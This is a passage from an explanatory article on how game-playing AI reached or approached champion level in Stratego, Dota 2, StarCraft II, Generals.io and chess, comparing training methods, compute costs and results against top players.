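Pluribus calculated its original strategy in about 12,400 core hours, one five-hundredth of what Libratus had used for the same stage. Libratus always had to solve a hand through to the end, so recalculating in the early rounds took too much computation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to look only a few actions ahead by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. The resulting program beat earlier top programs while using orders of magnitude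 less compute. An earlier program, DeepStack, also looked only part of the way ahead, but it used more than a million core hours of training and beat only professionals below the top level, never the best existing programs.

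## Stratego: the last step taken at a fraction of the cost

Libratus could plan for every hand its opponent might hold, because two private cards make only 1,326 possible hands. In the board wargame Stratego, each player starts with 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. Even though some pieces are identical, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs, a player can arrange them in about 1.4 × 10³³ different ways (40!/(8! × 6! × 5! × 4!³ × 3! × 2!)). Gabriele Farina of MIT, who helped build the strongest Stratego program, said that methods from poker "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

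Players set up their pieces on the four rows nearest them, then take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and usually removes the lower-ranked one. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move. Until a piece has fought, the opponent can only infer what it is. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that runs from a known Colonel is probably weaker, unless its owner is bluffing.

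### DeepNash reaches expert level

Stratego programs had barely reached amateur level after decades of work when DeepMind built DeepNash. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash learned the game from scratch by self-play. When information is hidden, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that favours rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. DeepMind changed the learning process so that the program's strategy settled close to a Nash equilibrium instead. DeepNash chose its moves directly from the trained network, without search.

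DeepMind trained DeepNash on 1,024 TPU nodes, over about 5.5 billion games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon, which put it in the top three of the site's rankings for that year and for all time.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that these opponents were far below the best. Most players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in this argument because they built a rival program, but DeepNash's results at the 2023 world championship support it. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost nine, and its losses included games against most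 of the highest-ranked players it met. It had therefore probably made some of the progress needed to reach world-champion play, but it was still weaker than the champion.

### Training that settles down

Six researchers at four American universities built the rival program, Ataraxos. They posted the first version of their paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, in November 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

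Ataraxos has one network that sets up the 40 pieces, square by square, and another that chooses moves. The two networks learn together from games the program plays against itself. The move network's input includes the last 32 moves and a record of each piece's behaviour, such as whether it has ever threatened a known piece or retreated from one.

After each batch of games, training shifted the networks towards choices that had done better than expected. To keep the strategy from cycling, the researchers limited how far a single update could change it and added a pull towards random play. As training went on, the move network's updates got smaller and the pull towards random play got weaker.

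The pull towards random play also stops the program from becoming predictable too early, which would give away its hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues compare this randomness to a reserve of energy. The program never reaches full strength if the pull weakens too slowly, but if it weakens too fast, the program improves quickly at first and then has little capacity left to learn, and opponents can often exploit it easily. A badly chosen training schedule could therefore stall progress near the top of the ladder, even if the next levels of the game were no harder to learn.

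The researchers also trained the move network only on moves that seemed much better or much worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. It also made the final program stronger, for reasons they can't yet fully explain.

With these brakes in place, the team could use policy-gradient methods, a general-purpose family of training algorithms that dates from the 1990s. A study by Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Ataraxos, found that these methods sometimes beat algorithms based on game theory in games with hidden information. According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would clearly do better. Straka and Schmid used a similar general method on a modest budget in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The approach doesn't depend on some peculiarity of Stratego,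 since Sokota and colleagues also applied their techniques to the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu and beat the best earlier programs in both.

### Searching over guesses

DeepMind had done without search because there were far too many possible arrangements to consider. Ataraxos considers only a sample of them. After the self-play training, the researchers trained a third network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. During a game, the program then chooses each move as follows:

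1. Draw a sample of possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the guessing network.
2. For each candidate move, play on from the sampled arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. Stop after 40 plies and average the network's estimates of who will win.
3. Make moves with a high average more likely and the others less likely.
4. Pick a move at random according to the new probabilities.

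The third step is one more training update, applied only to the position on the board. If π(a) is the probability that the move network gives to move a, and Q(a) is the average from step 2, the new probability is roughly proportional to

π(a) × e^(Q(a)/0.02).

This leaves out a much weaker pull towards random play. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a move with a chance of winning one percentage point higher than another's has a Q that is 0.02 higher. If the network previously gave both moves the same probability, the better move is now 2.7 times as likely as the other.

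The formula penalizes the search for departing from the move network's choices. On the researchers' own rating scale, the network scored 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it, but only 1,733 when the search ran without the penalty. That search had found moves that worked only against the move network's quirks. Replacing the trained guesses with ones that assume a randomly playing opponent lowered the rating by about 70 points, more than half of what search had gained, though the margins of error are wide.

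With search, Ataraxos took 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, a graphics processor for AI work, compared with about 0.004 seconds for its network alone. Search added 123 rating points for roughly 300 times the compute, or about 50 points for each tenfold increase. Chess programs historically gained 242 points from each tenfold increase in speed. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo can understate gaps in skill in Stratego, because good play is partly random. They also say their search can't keep improving with more compute, since it imitates a single training update. KataGo needed search to pass the best humans, but most of Ataraxos's strength comes from its training.

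### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles, and he has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. The researchers paid him to play Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus three seconds per move. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. The archive also calls the margin unprecedented at the highest level of human play, where the risks players have to take keep scores close.

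The program's score of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although with only 20 games the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 600. If the players were equal, a given side would win 15 or more of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were not independent, so these calculations are only approximate. But Niemeijer's chance to learn from earlier games should have helped him, so it is hard to see how it could explain such a lopsided result. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that 20 games are few for finding a hidden flaw. The ring trick that beat KataGo came from a program trained over a huge number of games solely to beat it.

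Ataraxos also played differently from the best human players. It often put its Flag in a back corner, which players consider hard to defend, and its strong pieces near the front. Its moves revealed little about its pieces, it used some bluffs that people consider too risky, and it kept defending positions that looked lost. Players said it seemed uncannily lucky, with the right piece always in the right place. It had learned entirely from self-play, so human habits didn't influence its training.

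At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games and lost two, so its success did not depend on one opponent's style.

The researchers also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, a faster game with eight pieces a side, and tested it in 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. The first three series used only the other networks, because the guessing network was still in training.

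| Version | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg, world no. 4 | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Without search | Sébastien Crot, world no. 3 | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Without search | Pim Niemeijer, world no. 1 | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer, world no. 1 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

The third result doesn't show that the networks alone were better than Niemeijer, since an equal player would do at least as well in the decisive games more than a quarter of the time. An equal player would do at least as well as the fourth result less than 1 percent of the time, and by then Niemeijer had faced very similar play for 50 games. The improvement from one series to the next could be luck, but it agrees with what the researchers measured in full Stratego.

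### The cost beside DeepNash's

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100s for a week and 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Record at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

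Sokota and colleagues calculated both costs, relying for DeepNash's on one of its developers' memory of how long the training took. They put the saving at about 500-fold, but better learning explains only part of it. Ataraxos needed about one thirty-fourth as many games, so each game must have cost around a fifteenth as much. Newer chips and a purpose-built simulator, designed for about ten million board updates per second, helped reduce the cost per game. The $8,000 covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the researchers' salaries.

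Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. The Ataraxos team proposed a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Older Stratego programs are of little use for comparing the two, because Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of the five the researchers tried. The world championship records are the best substitute. If the two groups of opponents were equally strong, the records imply a gap of about 380 Elo points. Luck alone would produce such a difference less than 1 percent of the time, but the opponents may have differed, and the size of the gap depends heavily on Ataraxos's two losses.

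DeepMind's large training run reached expert level but not champion level, though nobody has shown that a still larger run would have failed. If DeepNash had gained about 240 points from each tenfold increase in training compute, as programs did in several other games, closing a gap of 380 points would have taken about 40 times the compute and cost $120 million to $180 million. If the compute that a given budget buys grows 48 percent a year, that price would have taken a little over nine years to fall to what DeepMind spent. Ataraxos arrived about three and a half years after DeepNash's games on Gravon. The gain from added compute may be quite different in Stratego, so this estimate shows only that reaching champion level through scale would have been slow or expensive.

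The new techniques made champion-level play affordable, but they would have made expert-level play cheaper as well. The low cost therefore does not show that, under a single method, the last steps take less compute than the earlier ones. More compute still made Ataraxos stronger. When the researchers trained it without spreading the work over many processors, its rating followed a curve of similar shape but stayed much lower.

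## Real-time strategy games: finished and unfinished climbs

In a real-time strategy game, unlike in Stratego, both sides give orders continuously, so a program can win by acting faster than a person as well as by deciding better. Whether it has surpassed the champion therefore depends partly on the limits its developers put on its speed and its view of the map. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a cut-down version of Dota 2, and an inexpensive program outplayed everyone at Generals.io. DeepMind's AlphaStar did not reach the level of the best StarCraft II players.

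### OpenAI Five: from amateurs to champions in ten months

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five used a copy of the same neural network for each hero and made about 20,000 decisions per game, which lasts about 45 minutes. It learned entirely from self-play. A fifth of its training games were against older versions of itself, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

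*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists OpenAI Five's main matches. The table adds the training compute where OpenAI has published enough to work it out. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | 11 |
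| 5 August 2018 | Team of mostly former professionals | 2–1 | 35 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | – |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0–2 | about 100 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | – |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | – |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | – |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | about 770 |

OpenAI (2018) announced in June that its program, OpenAI Five, had started to beat amateur teams. *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that on 5 August the program beat a team ranked in the 99.95th percentile of players. It lost the third game of that match after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Before that game started, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent.

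The final stretch, from amateur teams to the champions, took ten months and about 70 times the compute. Nearly seven eighths of all the compute came after the August defeats. The stretch needed few new ideas. OpenAI (2019), in *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, says that the researchers had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but that the main change after August was longer training. Irpan (2019) likewise argued in a blog post that a program at semi-professional level needs mostly training time and steady small improvements to reach professional level.

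Two wins are weak evidence of superiority, since an equal team would win both games a quarter of the time. OG had won the last world championship, but Irpan points out that one ranking placed it only about 11th by the time of the match. The program's 12 straight wins against professional teams from October onwards are better evidence, because an evenly matched team would do that once in 4,096 attempts.

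### What a fresh start cost

OpenAI tracked the program's progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On OpenAI's scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points, equivalent to about 240 Elo points, means winning about 80 percent of games.

The April version won 99.9 percent of its games against the August version, a gap of about 1,200 Elo points for eight times the compute. Chess programs historically gained only about 220 points from such an increase. But the result overstates the April version's improvement, because the game's publisher had changed the rules in the meantime and the August version had never trained on the new ones. Berner and colleagues think this bias also contributed to a sharp upturn late in the rating curve, at around 600 petaflop/s-days.

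After the win over OG, OpenAI trained a new program, called Rerun, from scratch with the final rules and network design. Rerun took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what the original had used, and won over 98 percent of its games against the original. The original needed more compute because the researchers were still building the system as it trained. They changed the program more than twenty times and carried the trained network over each time, a procedure they called surgery. Starting again after every change would have taken an estimated 40 months. But surgery also made the original level off at a lower strength than Rerun reached.

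Because Rerun trained under one set of rules, its ratings are a better guide to the relative length of each stage. It reached 210 after 13 days, 232 after 20, 245 after 33 and 258 after 42. It reached beginner level within the first 13 days, and gaining the last fifth of its rating took more than two thirds of the 42 days. This is further evidence against the claim that reaching beginner level is most of the work.

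Rerun gained 16 points a day at first and between one and three a day later, but its gains per doubling of training time showed no clear decline, at about 35, 18 and 37 points in the three later intervals. OpenAI adjusted the training settings at the start of each interval, so these figures can't separate the difficulty of the game from the effect of the settings. OpenAI stopped the run once it had passed the original, while it was still improving.

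More machines can shorten such a run, though not in proportion. In smaller experiments, processing eight times as much data at once made early training about 2.5 times as fast. The benefit seemed to grow as the program got stronger, but OpenAI tested this only well below professional level.

### The missing heroes and the public games

OpenAI Five beat the champions at a restricted version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI banned items that let a player control several units at once. Its heroes bought items according to hand-written rules. The program received all visible information directly from the game at every step, while people have to click around to find some of it. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than the 250 that people typically need in simple visual tests, although people probably react more slowly in a real game.

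The small pool of heroes also made it easy to choose a team. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million possible match-ups, and OpenAI had the program estimate its chances of winning each one beforehand. With 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶, far too many to list.

It is unclear how much training the full game would take. In one experiment, using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20 percent. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the program reached about the 95th percentile with the new heroes and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The second result deserves more weight because the program was playing at a much higher level, where the difficulty may lie.

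In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 bot for four days. The bot won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins, but without them the bot's win rate is still 99.0 percent. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that one team won ten times.

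Ten wins by a single team suggest that it had a repeatable method, but it is impossible to tell how reliable the method was without knowing how often the team lost. After the championship match, OG's captain, N0tail, had said that his team would win at least one of five further games and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. He thought the program handled vision on the map badly. Nobody could test his predictions because OpenAI retired the program from competition. The program could beat professional teams at the restricted game, but it is unknown whether it could have kept beating people who had time to study it.

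### AlphaStar and the dispute over speed

StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players. Each gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings while seeing only what is near their own units. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, whose different units call for different strategies. A player may control hundreds of units, so people who give orders faster have a large advantage.

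*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programmers could have written a beginner-level bot when the first StarCraft came out in 1998, and that reaching high professional level took about 21 more years. Progress was very uneven. Before AlphaStar, StarCraft bots had not beaten even strong casual players, although some gave tens of thousands of orders a minute. AlphaStar then surpassed these players within one well-funded project.

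DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, then had many versions of it play each other in a league. Some of them, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses in the main versions, much like the programs that later learned to beat KataGo. In a smaller test, adding exploiters raised the main versions' rating by about 280 Elo points.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Dario Wünsch (TLO) by five games to none. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. After another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. MaNa was a Protoss specialist who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. All the games used the same map and the same pairing of races.

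DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) stressed that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These averages are misleading because TLO's figure included many rapid repeats of the same key, and DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A few seconds of precise control often decide a battle, so peak speed matters more than the average. AlphaStar could also see every visible unit on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

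DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, not because of its speed or wider view of the map. A version that had to move a camera was almost as strong in DeepMind's internal tests, but MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game. The prototype had trained for only seven days, so that single loss is weak evidence about the camera's effect. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considered the complaints about superhuman speed and accuracy mostly correct, but found these advantages harder to measure than they looked.

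### The ladder result under tighter limits

For its next test, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Protoss version averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for people. In the fastest 0.1 percent of moments, it was slower than people, at about 500 compared with 740. TLO judged the conditions very fair, though he was also a co-author of the paper.

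No set of limits would satisfy everybody. A program limited to a human's average speed may still click more accurately than a person, and one limited to a human's reaction time may still watch the whole screen at once. Canaan and colleagues (2019) argue that AI systems differ so much from people and from each other that no game allows a fully fair comparison. Tighter limits don't always weaken a program. In one of DeepMind's experiments, AlphaStar ended up about 150 Elo points stronger with its action limit than without one, possibly because the unlimited version spent its training on fine control of units and learned fewer strategies.

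AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's European ladder in three versions, one for each race. They won 61 of 90 games against highly rated opponents and reached Grandmaster, the top league, placing above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players. That left between 100 and 200 people ahead of it. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* put the number who could still beat it at 50 to 100.

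TLO's ladder rating was 6,336. AlphaStar's was 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. By the ladder's formula, TLO would win about 54 percent of games against the Protoss version and 81 percent against the Zerg version. An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten TLO 5–0, but this later one was rated below him with every race. Tighter limits are one likely reason. However, AlphaStar now also had to play several maps and all three races, while TLO's rating reflects games he chose to play, presumably with his best race.

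AlphaStar's three stages of training also provide evidence on whether imitation slows programs down near human level. DeepMind used games from players rated above 3,500, the top 22 percent. After imitation alone, AlphaStar averaged 3,699, near the bottom of that group, and league play then raised it to Grandmaster. Imitation did set a limit, but self-play without human games did far worse. In a shorter test, a version trained that way was weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game. A beginner at StarCraft must carry out thousands of sensible actions before an unfamiliar strategy succeeds, and random play almost never produces such a sequence.

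### Where the StarCraft climb stopped

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported in October 2019 that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, but that DeepMind considered the challenge complete. Since then, no program appears to have beaten the very best players on fair terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still gives AlphaStar's ladder rating as the milestone, and the October 2026 text of Plaat's book still describes the 2018 matches. Surveys can miss recent work, but they would be unlikely to miss a win over the world champion.

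AlphaStar's results show no sign that it had reached a limit. It was in the top 0.5 percent of players after 27 days of league training and in the top 0.15 percent after 44. The number of players ahead of it fell from about 450 to 135 while training time rose by 60 percent. If that pattern had continued, AlphaStar would have reached first place after about seven times as much training, or ten months on the same hardware. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the true gain between the two tests was smaller than measured. DeepMind had to stop the 27-day test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had spotted its accounts.

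More training might also have left some weaknesses in place. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was not even close to world-champion level and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. MaNa said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Its ladder opponents did not know whom they were playing, so those games did not show how it would do against someone who knew its habits. The climb ended because DeepMind stopped, and we don't know how hard the rest would have been.

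### Generals.io: from the top 25 to first place

Generals.io has a much smaller following and much simpler rules than the other two games. Two players expand armies across a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. They see only their own squares and the neighbouring ones, though a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and troops. Each player can make only one move per half-second turn. This limit removes most of the advantage a program could gain from speed, although a program can still use every turn without hesitating or misclicking.

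In 2025, Straka and Schmid's program zero v3 reached the top 25 on the public ladder. It first learned by imitating expert games, then trained through self-play with extra rewards its developers had designed to guide it. Their next program, built with Viliam Lisý, used neither imitation nor extra rewards. Its only reward came from winning or losing against its current self, and it trained for seven days on four graphics processors. In early training games, the two generals started a few squares apart, so that even random moves sometimes captured one, and the distance grew as the program improved. Like Ataraxos, the program learned only from moves that seemed much better or worse than expected.

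Straka and Schmid also compared programs trained with and without the hand-designed rewards. Those with the rewards were about 150 Elo points ahead after one day of training but only 90 ahead after two. This suggests that human guidance mainly speeds up early progress, although the test used much less training than the final program received.

The new program then played on the ladder for two months in 2026 and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. The table shows its results against people, with the Elo lead that each win rate implies. The ratings in the first column come from the site.

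| Opponents | Games | Won | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% | 353 |
| Rated 80 to 89 | 235 | 84.3% | 291 |
| Rated 90 to 99 | 330 | 79.7% | 238 |
| Rated 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% | 144 |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% | 180 |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% | 100 |

The program beat the two strongest human players, Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, 189–67 and 32–18, including a few games played after the two months. Against an equally strong opponent, it would do as well as 32–18 by luck about 3 percent of the time, but 189–67 is too lopsided to be luck. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, had 256 games in which to find a weakness and still lost almost three quarters of them. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar faced a comparable test against a top player.

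The falling win rates imply that players rated 100 or more are about 210 Elo points stronger than those rated below 80, and that the program is another 144 points stronger. The largest gap between neighboring groups of players, 94 points, separates the top two, while the lower gaps are 62 and 53 points. The gaps may widen toward the top, but with 158 games in the top group, the margin of error is too wide to be sure. Even a clearly superior program loses often in this game, probably because both sides move at once and hide their plans, so a weaker player can win by guessing well.

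The program also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, and its one loss was due to a connection failure. That is far more lopsided than its results against any group of people, though zero v3 had ranked among the top 25. Games between programs seem to exaggerate differences in strength here too, so the last part of the climb was probably shorter than this match suggests.

Much of the low cost came from a new simulator, which runs up to 43 million turns a second on one graphics processor, about 4,900 times as many as the earlier simulator ran on a 64-thread computer. Training took 28 processor-days, while AlphaStar's league used about 17,000 on older chips. Researchers can rewrite a game as simple as Generals.io to run this fast, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 are large commercial programs. OpenAI needed tens of thousands of ordinary processors just to run its Dota 2 training games. Anyone who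 wanted to bring StarCraft play the rest of the way to world-champion level would probably face similar costs and gain less publicity than DeepMind could in 2019.

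## Language models learning to play games

Nearly all the programs discussed so far were built for a single game, and even AlphaZero's method needs a separate training run for each game. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn mainly by predicting text. Their chess results give some idea of whether a system not built for a particular game progresses through the levels of play in the same way.

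Two different kinds of system are described as language models playing chess. The first is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained only on chess data. Given a position, it can only output a move or an estimate of who is winning. The second is a general language model that reads the position as text, writes out its reasoning, and names a move, which is not guaranteed to be legal.

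### Chess networks without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known system of the first kind, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. Stockfish had done the searching in advance, which took the equivalent of about 8,900 days on one processor.

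They trained networks of three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Parameters | Rating in games between programs | Rating against bots on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |

Whether the gains from larger networks diminished depends on which rating is used. In games between programs, the first increase in size added about 200 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the second added about 130. Against bots on Lichess, the gains were about 90 and 480. Three networks are too few to establish whether gains diminish with size.

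Against people, the largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, almost 600 points above its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while bots play on, that bots punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a move would draw the game by repetition. When it is winning easily, it gives many moves the same top score and may switch between plans without finishing the game. The researchers added workarounds for both problems. For the second, they let Stockfish choose among the winning moves, so the 2895 rating includes a little help from an engine.

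The network was also much weaker than the engine it learned from. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, was rated 2713 against bots, 414 points higher than the network. The researchers did not know whether closing that gap would take a larger network or a new idea.

A later system, Queen, combines the two kinds. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a chess network from Leela to a small general language model, which uses the network's internal representation of the board to write a move and an explanation. In each round of training, the model analyzed the positions after its best candidate moves, combined those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating of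 2730 in Lichess blitz.

Most of Queen's chess knowledge comes from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the chess network alone was rated 2987, while the language model without it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen's rating also comes from only 32 games, all against engines, so its margin of error is at least about 120 points.

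### General models from 2023 to 2026

People who tried ChatGPT at chess after its release in late 2022 saw it make elementary blunders and illegal moves, as The Spectator's *llm chess* recalls. But GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, played respectable club chess when given the game so far in standard notation. Ruoss and colleagues rated it 1755 against bots. They left out GPT-4 because earlier tests had found it struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was probably continuing game records like those in its training data, a skill that models tuned for conversation seem to have partly lost.

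In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had 44 models each play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Although the models could ask for a list of legal moves, ordinary models won 0.7 percent of their games and lost 72 percent because they failed to give a valid answer. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, won 45 percent and lost 24 percent for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium setting.

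The main series of public contests is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions. It opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout for eight models. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) reports that all four first-round matches ended 4–0. o3 won the event, ahead of Grok 4. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) estimates their human ratings at 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, based on a longer series in which the models had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal.

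By November 2026, Game Arena covered 39 models and ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets the weakest model's chess rating at zero. On that scale, o3 is rated 931 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first at 1648.

| Model and release date | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | Ruoss and colleagues | 1755 against Lichess bots |
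| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Kolasani and colleagues | Won 1 of 30 games against random moves |
| o3, April 2025 | Kolasani and colleagues | 758 at its low setting, on a chess.com scale |
| o3, April 2025 | Game Arena, reported by Chessdom | About 1686, estimated human rating |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201, Lichess blitz scale |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | Plomecka and colleagues | 717 points above o3 in games between models |

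The two ratings for o3 differ by more than 900 points. The reasoning setting, rating scale and instructions all differed, and Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the conversation. A difference of a few hundred points between two rows therefore means little if different people measured the ratings.

An independent public list gives a more consistent series of ratings by having models play each other and engines of known Lichess strength. It rates GPT-4 at 6, o3 at 1334, Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 at 1963, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178. A player that moves at random is rated 400. GPT-4 is below that because a second illegal attempt at the same move loses the game, and 13 percent of its first attempts were illegal. If its second attempts were no better, it would have about a 50 percent chance of forfeiting over 40 moves. The share of illegal first attempts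 fell to 0.8 percent for o3 and 0.2 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How far the best model is from masters and engines

The independent list rates Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, or roughly 2130 on the scale used in international tournaments. This would put it just below master level, but the rating is based on only 13 games at that setting and has a margin of error of about 200 points either way. Adding its 717-point lead over o3 to o3's estimated human rating gives about 2400. This higher figure is probably too high, since games between programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

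If Gemini 4 Carbon's true rating lies between these figures, it is 480 to 750 points below the highest human rating and would score between 1 and 6 percent against a player of that strength. It is also at least 1,100 points below the best engines. According to Chessdom, a program needs an estimated rating of 3000 to enter the main engine championship.

A model's general ability poorly predicts how well it plays chess. Claude Opus 5 is 84 points ahead of the much older o3 across Game Arena's ten games, but about 240 points behind it at chess. Opus 5 ranks sixth of 39 models at checkers and 26th at chess. Part of the reason may be that companies include different amounts of chess in training.

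### Poker between models

Game Arena added poker in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). It uses two-player no-limit hold'em, the form of poker in which Libratus beat professionals. By November, 28 models had played about 30,000 matches of 100 hands each, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost of the ten-game project. Because the models played only each other, their ratings don't show how far they are from professional level.

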